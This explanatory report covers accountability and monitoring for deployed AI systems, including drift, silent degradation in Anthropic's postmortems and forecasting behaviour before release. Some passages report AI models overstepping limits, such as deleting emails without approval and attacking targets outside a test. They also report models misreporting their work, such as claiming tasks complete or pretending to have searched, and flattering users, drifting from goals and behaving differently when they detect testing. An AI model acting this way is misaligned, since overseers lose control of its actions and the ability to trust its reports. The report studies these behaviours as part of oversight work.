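# Behavioural accountability for deployed AI systems: tracing model behaviour from evaluation through runtime to business outcomes

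## What it means to account for the behaviour of a deployed AI system

Behavioural accountability is an organisation's ability to explain and answer for what a deployed AI system did, using evidence that links the system's tests, configuration, actions and results. The idea of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Most of the tools for practising it with AI come from software operations, where engineers have long monitored running programs for faults. Both apply when an AI system does more than produce text, such as when it pays out money, changes a record or turns a customer away.

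A fictional online retailer has a refund assistant that handles 100,000 customer conversations a week. Each conversation ends in one decision, to refund or not. The retailer is the deployer, meaning the party that puts the AI to use, and it rents the underlying language model from a provider. In tests before release, the assistant made the wrong decision in 2% of conversations, either paying a refund that the returns policy ruled out or refusing one that the policy allowed. A customer complains that the assistant refused her a refund the policy allowed. A copy of the chat may show that she is right, but it won't show whether the retailer knew this could happen, whether the assistant she used was the one the retailer had tested, or how many other customers got the same answer.

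### Who answers to whom

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a manager. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, separates being accountable from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or pressure from an ombudsman who has no power to impose fines.

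Bovens developed his definition with European public bodies in mind, so it doesn't perfectly fit a company with a chatbot. The retailer's forums are the customer, the finance department, an internal auditor and sometimes a regulator, and not all of them can compel an answer. But the definition allows for informal and self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so it probably covers the retailer too.

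The obligation to account for an AI assistant's behaviour has to rest with people and organisations, because the assistant can generate a paragraph that reads like an explanation but cannot be fined or dismissed. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, matches each party to the records it can answer with. The provider has its evaluation reports and its model card, a published description of the model and its limits. The application's developer has the application's logs and the history of what data it retrieved. The deploying organisation has its policies and audit trails. No party has all of these records. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, therefore recommends that providers tell deployers what uses they intend, and that deployers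 report back what changes they made and what effects followed.

People often use "accountability" to mean transparency, explainability or liability, which are related but distinct. A retailer that publishes its refund statistics is transparent, but Bovens treats openness only as a prerequisite for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what the retailer publishes. Explainability concerns how a model arrived at an output. An engineer could fully explain the refusal without anyone deciding whether it was acceptable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that supporters of Bovens's framework regard transparency and explainability as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The OECD's AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* uses "liability" for the adverse legal results of acting or failing to act. A court might hold the retailer liable even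 if the retailer cannot say what happened, which Chaturvedi and colleagues call "punishment without proof". The retailer might also owe its auditor an explanation for something that broke no law.

Bovens also stresses that the actor gives its account after the fact. For software this is difficult in practice, because the evidence has to be recorded before anyone knows which questions will be asked. *Accountability Capture* (2025) interprets Bovens to mean that record-keeping supports accountability where the records help someone give an account to a forum. By that standard, even a large store of chat logs does little if nobody can match the logs to a complaint.

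### Four links from test to outcome

For the retailer to answer its customer, four kinds of evidence have to connect.

| Link | What an investigator asks | What goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test claim | What did the organisation establish before release, and under which conditions? | Whether the failure was a known risk or a surprise |
| Configuration | Exactly which system produced this output? | Whether the test results apply to it at all |
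| Runtime behaviour | What did the system receive, produce and do in this case? | Where the decision went wrong |
| Outcome | What followed for the customer and the business? | Whether the behaviour did harm, how much and to whom |

A test score needs context before it can serve as a claim about a system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which works mainly from automated driving, frames the central question as what a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions. "2% wrong" becomes usable once the retailer adds which conversations it tested on, which returns policy applied and who decided what counted as wrong. The claim also needs a stated limit, because most tests before release take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI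 Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

The configuration link depends on a distinction between the model and the system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus its prompts, tools, retrieved data, serving software and settings. Srivastava (2026) observes in *R-BED* that evaluations usually describe the model, while the decision to deploy concerns the system. For example, a model that behaves acceptably alone can overstep once somebody attaches a tool that moves money. The refund assistant could use the same model and still approve late returns under one prompt and refuse them under another.

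Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, requires everything that shapes behaviour to match between the evaluated system and the running one, apart from differences that somebody intended and declared. This covers source code, model version, instructions, retrieval settings, tool definitions, runtime settings and environment. Identical code is not enough, because the model version can change while the code stays the same. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 software-delivery and AI-serving platforms and found none that by default records a fingerprint of this whole bundle, meaning an identifier that changes whenever the contents do. However, a fingerprint of the code already covers everything if the model version is fixed, the prompts are in the source code, the tools are static and the system retrieves nothing at runtime.

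Evidence of runtime behaviour usually takes the form of a trace, which records one request from start to finish. A trace is made up of spans, each covering one step, such as a model call or an order lookup. For the complaining customer, it would show whether the assistant found her order, which passage of the returns policy it retrieved and whether it ever called the refund tool. These records are often split across systems. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the barriers to monitoring, so the retailer may well keep the chat in one system and the order lookup in another. Even a complete trace shows only what the assistant did, and somebody still has to decide whether that was right.

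Outcomes need evidence of their own because a failure and a harm are different events. If a member of staff reverses a wrong refusal within the hour, the customer loses little. Harm can also occur with no failure at all, for instance when the assistant correctly applies an unfair policy. For harm that does begin with a failure, Srivastava writes the expected loss per conversation as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

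Each term depends on the configured system, and tests of the model mainly help estimate the first term. The probability of harm depends on the safeguards between a wrong decision and the customer, such as a human check or a spending limit. The severity has to come from business records. To link the trace to those records, the retailer needs a join key, an identifier such as an order number that appears in both the trace and the later refund or complaint. The formula follows from the definitions of its terms and is not a forecast. Srivastava has not tested the wider method in practice.

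### Monitoring and observability

Engineers distinguish monitoring from observability, though vendors tend to blur the two. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide from a Google Cloud research programme on software delivery, ties monitoring to metrics or logs that a team defines in advance. Observability is the ability to explore patterns that nobody defined beforehand. The term comes from control theory, where it means how well a system's internal state can be inferred from its outputs.

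At the retailer, monitoring might cover response times, failed tool calls and the share of conversations that end in a refund. It can trigger alarms only for quantities that somebody thought to measure. Observability allows an engineer investigating the complaint to group last week's refusals by product type, then by prompt version, then by the policy passage the assistant retrieved, and look for a pattern. This works only if the traces recorded those details at the time.

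Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system in working use. They distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is running consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Their other categories are human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Refund errors are a functionality problem and can occur even when the service runs without interruption. Practitioners report a shortage of reference answers for checking functionality, because correct labels are expensive, arrive late or never arrive.

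### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software often draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the effect of this randomness through an agent, a system that uses a model to take actions as well as to write. The text becomes an action, such as a call to a refund tool. The action returns an observation, such as an order status, which becomes part of the input to the next step. A different token early on can therefore lead to a different decision at the end. In the paper's customer-support example, the agent responds to the same message by asking a clarifying question in one run, checking the account in another, and recommending escalation to a human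 in a third.

Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so repeating a request should produce the same output, but often it doesn't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature 0, outputs differed roughly a quarter of the time for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and under a tenth of the time for llama3.1-8b, a small open model from Meta.

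The main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, is arithmetic. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is and can alter the order in which the chips add numbers. The answer one customer gets may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

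No model setting can remove the differences that arise when someone updates an order database between two runs, a new document appears in the search results, or a tool times out. Hydari and Iqbal note that a model call repeats exactly if the model, its input, the random-number state and the numerical environment are all the same. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot hold all of these fixed.

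So a single wrong refund doesn't prove that anything has changed, and the retailer has to state its test claim as a rate. Its trace has to record what the assistant did, because an engineer who reruns a customer's request may get a correct answer even if the customer got a wrong one.

### Four kinds of drift

Variation of this sort exists even when everything stays the same. Drift is a change over time, and people use the word for at least four different changes:

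- **Input drift:** after a holiday sale, far more customers ask about returning gifts.
- **System drift:** the provider updates the model, or someone at the retailer rewrites a line of the prompt.
- **Behaviour drift:** the assistant starts to refuse a kind of request that it approved last month.
- **World drift:** the retailer cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 while the assistant goes on quoting 30.

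The distinction between input, system and behaviour drift matters because the evidence for each is different. Input drift can raise the error rate even if the assistant treats each kind of request as before. For example, if it has always handled gifts badly, it will make more errors when more requests involve gifts. System drift is routine. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers change weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, and that deployers alter prompts and retrieved data, so customers may be using a different system a week after an inspection. Comparing configurations would reveal these changes, provided that both providers and deployers disclose them. Behaviour drift shows up in the outputs, and may be the only visible sign of a change that the provider did not announce.

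World drift is hard to detect by comparing today's answers with last month's, because the answers stay the same but become wrong as the world changes. One kind of drift can also contribute to another. A participant in NIST's workshops raised the problem of users who change their behaviour as they get used to a system. For example, customers who discover that a certain phrase tends to produce a refund will use it more, so the assistant's past behaviour causes its inputs to drift.

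### A fault inside the average

Some time after release, the retailer's refund assistant develops a fault. The fault raises the error rate from 2% to 32% in 0.8% of conversations and leaves everything else working as before.

| Conversations | Number per week | Wrong decisions before | Wrong decisions after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the fault | 800 | 16 | 256 |
| Without the fault | 99,200 | 1,984 | 1,984 |
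| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 2,240 (2.24%) |

The customers in the affected group face sixteen times the old error rate, and the retailer makes 240 extra wrong decisions a week, but the overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.24%. Nothing crashes, and each wrong decision is written as a fluent message and logged as a completed request. An alarm set at 2.5% would not go off even if the fault spread to twice as many conversations, since the overall rate would then be 2.48%. The team can tell 2.24% from 2% only if it checks enough conversations.

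The weekly rate doesn't help with the complaint either. If the customer's conversation was among the 800, the odds are about fifteen to one that the fault caused the wrong decision, because only 16 of the 256 errors in that group would have happened anyway. If it was among the other 99,200, the fault didn't cause the decision. The retailer can tell her which case applies only if it recorded enough about her conversation to know which group it was in.

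## How AI systems get worse without raising an error

The fault in the refund assistant is an example of silent degradation, a fall in output quality that produces no error, crash or alarm. Ordinary web software reports many of its own failures. When a database times out, for example, the server returns an error code and an engineer gets an alert. *The Six-Month Cliff* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that with a language model, status codes, response times and error rates can all look normal while users get wrong answers.

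Silent degradation can start in any of several layers around the model.

| Layer | What it contains | How the refund assistant could get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software and hardware | The servers, chips and code that run the model | Some requests go to a wrongly configured server |
| Harness | The software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory | The assistant loses the order number halfway through a chat |
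| Prompts and defaults | Standing instructions and settings | After a new rule to keep replies short, the assistant stops checking purchase dates |
| Retrieved data | Documents and records that the system looks up | The search index still holds last year's returns policy |
| Users' requests | What customers ask and how they phrase it | Gift returns, which the assistant handles badly, triple after a sale |
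| The world | The facts that make an answer right or wrong | A new consumer law gives customers longer to return goods |

The model itself can also get worse. For example, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users. Providers don't always announce such changes. But in two well-documented cases at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the causes were outside the model itself.

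### Serving software and hardware

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needs its own optimisations. A change can therefore break the model on one kind of chip but not the others.

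The earliest bug sent requests to the wrong servers. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began routing some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the most text a model can take in at once.) Short requests got worse answers on those servers. At first the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

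Those percentages understate what some people experienced because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-ups tended to go there too. With random routing at a rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 messages would have had about a 30% chance of hitting the wrong server at least once, and usually only once. Sticky routing concentrates the bad answers in fewer conversations. In the extreme case, a rate of 16% could mean that one user in six gets only bad answers and the rest get none. Anthropic reports that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

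The misrouted share also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two companies using the same model under the same name that month could have had very different experiences.

A separate bug corrupted the output after Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its Google TPU servers on 25 August. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context. Users might find a Thai word in the middle of an answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in code. This was probably the easiest of the bugs to recognise, and Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

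The remaining bug was much harder to find. It involved the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. Claude's next-token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the chips work natively with 32-bit ones, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could then identify different ones, because one rounded more coarsely than the other. As a result, the most likely token was sometimes excluded. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

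In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the rounding problem properly and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k, a shortcut the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This shortcut should make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could again drop the most probable token.

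For example, suppose the refund assistant is about to write its decision. The model gives "approve" a probability of 70%, "refuse" 20% and everything else 10%. If the software loses "approve", the other probabilities scale up to total 100%. "Refuse" rises to 20/30, or about 67%, so the customer will probably get a polite and grammatical refusal.

The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. It has since switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

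Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and then with canary releases, which give a change to a small group of users first. None of these caught the bugs in time. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a coding agent makes a syntax error and then fixes it, a benchmark that scores only the finished program will not show the error. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which a real decline is hard to distinguish from random variation.

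Canary releases have the same weakness when a fault is rare. Suppose the retailer applies a change to 1% of its traffic, or 1,000 conversations a week, and checks every decision. Without any fault, it expects about 20 errors, give or take four or five by chance. The fault would add only two or three, which is less than the chance variation. A canary release of the original routing change also could not have shown how a load-balancing change three weeks later would affect it.

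### The harness, prompts and defaults

Users complained again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company says customers who called its models directly were unaffected.

In the earliest change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company restored it to high.

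A message in the product explained this change. But a company that had tested Claude Code at the default setting in February was using a different system after 4 March, even if its staff had changed nothing.

The most damaging change was probably a bug in how the harness managed the model's memory. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic also caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to reduce costs slightly. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, because it had to reprocess the history anyway.

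Instead, the software deleted the older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the software deleted the current turn's reasoning too. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

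The faulty code had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition few tests reproduce. Even after the complaints, Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty change with all the relevant code, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

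Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model tends to write at length, so that day Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

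We can't tell from a single 3% drop how much worse the product was for the average user. Anthropic also doesn't explain why a word limit should affect code quality. A plausible reason is that what an agent writes between tool calls becomes part of its input for the next step, so shorter notes leave it less information to work from.

Anthropic made all three changes to save time or computing power. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), a taxonomy of fifteen ways that applications fail, lists this as cost-driven degradation. Operators shorten inputs, fall back on weaker models or cache aggressively, and accuracy drops without triggering an alert.

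### Why the complaints were hard to explain

| Change | When it was active | Where it applied | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From 5 August 2025; fix deployed from 4 September | Some Sonnet 4 requests | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests on TPUs | Foreign characters, syntax errors |
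| Faulty token selection | Late August to 4 September 2025 or later, depending on the model | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Inconsistent quality |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default | Less capable work |
| Erased reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions resumed after an idle hour | Forgetfulness, repetition |
| Length instruction | 16 to 20 April 2026 | All Claude Code users on recent models | Poorer code |

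In both years the causes overlapped. Someone who resumed an old Claude Code session on 1 April 2026 could have been affected by both the lower effort and the erased reasoning, while a colleague who started a new session was affected only by the lower effort. Fixing one cause would have left many users still complaining, so the fix would have seemed not to work.

Each change also affected different users at different times, so users' reports contradicted each other. Anthropic says that in both cases it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. When negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, engineers did not immediately connect the two because the change had seemed routine. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers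 couldn't simply read the bad ones.

In 2026 many of Anthropic's staff were also using an internal version of Claude Code for testing new features, not the version customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the memory bug harder to reproduce. A change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get.

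Some suspected causes turned out to be unrelated. Claude Code had stopped showing most users the model's reasoning, which could easily look as if the model was reasoning less. On the forum Hacker News, bcherny from the Claude Code team replied that the change affected only the display.

Almost all the evidence about causes in these two cases comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect its servers. Both postmortems include dates and embarrassing details that a purely defensive account would have left out, so they are probably reliable about what the company found. It is less certain that the company found everything. Anthropic also says that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. That is consistent with the change of 4 March, when it deliberately accepted slightly less capable results in return for speed without changing the model. Customers would have had trouble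 distinguishing that change from a reduction in the quality of the model itself.

### Retrieved data, requests and the world

A system can also get worse when its operator has changed nothing. Many assistants search stored copies of documents before they answer, and those copies can go out of date. If the job that copies the returns policy into the refund assistant's search index stops running, the assistant will keep retrieving the old policy after a new one is issued. Faithfulness, a common quality check, measures whether an answer matches the retrieved text, so it doesn't detect that the text is out of date. ARTiBA's *AI Model Observability* gives the example of a model that scores 95% on faithfulness while repeating a business definition that has been wrong for six months.

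A tool's output format can also change. Suppose the retailer's order service switches from day-first to month-first dates. A purchase made on 3 April now arrives as 04/03, and the assistant may read it as 4 March and refuse a valid return, even though the lookup and every later step ran without an error.

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes a general pattern in which a pipeline drops, compresses or misroutes information that should shape the next response, while every component reports success. The paper proposes measuring how much each message reduces uncertainty about the next one, which requires no labels of right and wrong answers. Replacing a response with one from another turn lowered the measure by 87–92%, so it does respond to a broken link between messages. The logs contained no known pipeline faults, so it is still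 unclear whether the measure would catch one in a working system.

Input drift, such as the rush of gift returns after a holiday, can have a large effect by itself. If the refund assistant is wrong in 1.5% of ordinary returns and 10% of gift returns, and gift returns make up 6% of conversations, the overall error rate is about 2%. If the share of gift returns rises to 20%, the overall error rate becomes 3.2%.

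In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied 192 real shifts in user prompts between time periods, groups of users and regions. They trained 81 models, tested them on 57,600 prompts, and found an average performance loss of 73%. Because they trained these models for the study, the result probably applies best to a model tuned for one narrow group of users. A large general-purpose model may lose much less.

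The world can also change while the requests stay the same. A model's training stops at some date, and anything newer reaches it only through its prompt, tools or retrieved data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that some agents relied on outdated knowledge and refused to use AI models that were available.

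### Do 91% of models degrade?

Articles about monitoring repeat a figure suggesting that nearly every model gets worse with time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2022), which tested four standard kinds of statistical model: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a simple neural network. None was a language model. Each predicted a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, a flight's delay or a stock's closing price.

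For each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and then tested it on data from some time later, without retraining. They compared its error at that later date with its error at the start:

relative error after time *t* = mean squared error at time *t* ÷ mean squared error at deployment

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values, so a relative error of 2 means that this average has doubled. Vela and colleagues paired each of the four kinds of model with each of 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. They don't state how large a rise in error counted as degradation.

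The experiment used datasets chosen for their lack of abrupt changes, and many models still got worse, some of them suddenly after a good first year. On the same weather data, a neural network deteriorated sharply while a linear model stayed accurate. But the 128 pairs are not a representative sample, because 15 of the 32 datasets record delays at American airports and another 11 record share prices.

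The claim became broader as others repeated it. *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, published by Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, changed 91% of model–dataset pairs to 91% of machine-learning models. Verma's *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently* states that 91% of language models in production drift silently within 90 days. Verma credits this figure to another vendor, InsightFinder, and notes that nobody has independently verified the method.

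That version does not follow from the 2022 experiment, which involved no language models or production systems and produced no 90-day finding. A model that forecasts share prices tracks a changing process, so its errors can grow as its training data ages. But a refund assistant applies a written policy, and if the policy, the requests and the system all stay the same, time alone should not make it worse. InsightFinder may have its own evidence, but the matching number suggests that the claim comes from Vela and colleagues. Estimating the true share of systems that get worse would require sampling deployed systems and measuring the quality of each in the same way at two dates.

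### Drift within long agent sessions

An agent's behaviour can also change during a session, even when its model and settings stay the same. A coding agent may work for hours, and its growing history of instructions, tool results and earlier mistakes becomes the input for each new step.

The most alarming figures on drift come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which simulated 847 workflows and the agents in them, imitating the behaviour of older GPT and Claude models. It reports that drift cuts task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%, and becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The 42% fall is the gap between workflows already scored as unstable and those scored as stable, so its size is unsurprising. The results describe what would happen if agents drifted as the simulation assumes, and don't measure how often real agents drift.

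The evidence is better for compaction, in which the harness replaces a session's history with a summary as the session approaches the limit of the context window. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent only a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

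Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. They kept far more when the history was short, about 90% in one setting at 10,000 tokens. The sessions were artificial, since Wang and colleagues inserted most of the constraints into histories they had assembled from other conversations. But they also tested 126 constraints from real requests for software changes, and no method kept more than 28.6%. The loss is hard to notice because a good summary preserves the task, so the agent keeps making progress. When the researchers stored constraints separately and attached them to the summary, over 90% survived.

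Agents can drift from a goal as well as lose an instruction. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with orders to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted from its goal, while the newer models, all from 2025, kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. When a company switches models in the middle of a long task, or passes work from a cheap model to a better one, the session history may affect the new model's behaviour as much as the choice of model does.

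In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding sessions donated by developers. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy a few unrelated questions and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler text of the same length. After a real session, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might declare that its favourite language is Python. In a detailed test of one session, 17 of 23 models shifted noticeably. The shift had appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and then declined slightly, and compacting the session history made almost no difference to it.

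That does not fit well with the idea that an agent slowly wears out. The change is also mainly one of tone, and its size depends on the grader. When five AI models scored the answers, they disagreed even about the average direction of the change. In some tests, though, the shift caused practical problems, such as longer answers and broken formatting rules.

Observations of agents at work also provide little evidence of gradual decline. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or pushed back against a coding agent. They attributed 4.3% of these to lost context and 36.5% to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The 4.3% could be too low, because they couldn't determine a cause in more than a quarter of cases and counted only problems that a developer noticed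 and mentioned.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents as they extend their own code over many steps. Failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones by the same model on the same step, with a median duration ratio of 1.05. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In one case, an agent saw that its program returned an invalid value where the documentation specified zero, accepted this because the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

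## Predicting before release how a system will behave in use

A forecast can turn out to be wrong because it describes conversations that customers haven't had yet, whereas a test score describes only the conversations in the test. If the retailer reports that its refund assistant made the wrong decision in 2% of test conversations, nothing that customers experience later can contradict that figure. If the retailer instead predicts that the assistant will be wrong in 1.3% to 3% of refund conversations during its first four weeks, it can check those conversations to see whether the prediction was right.

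Like any test claim, such a forecast has to state its conditions, but it also has to state the period it covers. The retailer has to measure errors the same way before and after release. If staff label the test conversations and a program labels the live ones, the two error rates may differ only because of the change in labelling method.

### Why ordinary test suites forecast badly

Test suites often contain cases chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on these prompts with the same models' behaviour in ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 produced harassing content for 19% of the challenging prompts but in 0.056% of ordinary ChatGPT replies.

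Scores from a suite like this often don't rise and fall with the rates in use, so they are of limited help in forecasting. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of challenging prompts that led to help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. For extremist content, all four models had a failure rate of zero on the suite, but their rates in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

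Evaluation suites also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search.

### Tests that models recognise

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. The test would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.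 The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in compliance depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites a study that found models' explicit remarks about being tested had limited effect on their behaviour. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. Awareness can therefore affect behaviour, but a test isn't invalid just because models often recognise it.

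Models seem to develop some of their awareness of being tested during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a stage of o3's training that included no safety or alignment training. The model wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment in 2% of alignment tests at the start of that stage and in 20.6% at the end.

The effect on behaviour can also go in either direction, since a model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, and that in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the challenge. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, but the institute could not yet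 tell whether this affected the model's actions.

Some evaluators now decline to draw conclusions from their tests when a model often mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Partly for that reason, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator refused to give any assessment of another frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

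This is probably a smaller problem for a refund assistant than for safety tests, because models seem to react more to safety tests than to tests of ability. But the retailer can easily make it worse. If every test customer is called Test User and has order number 12345, a model may detect that it is being tested.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation. It uses real conversations with the current model to estimate how often its successor will misbehave:

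1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
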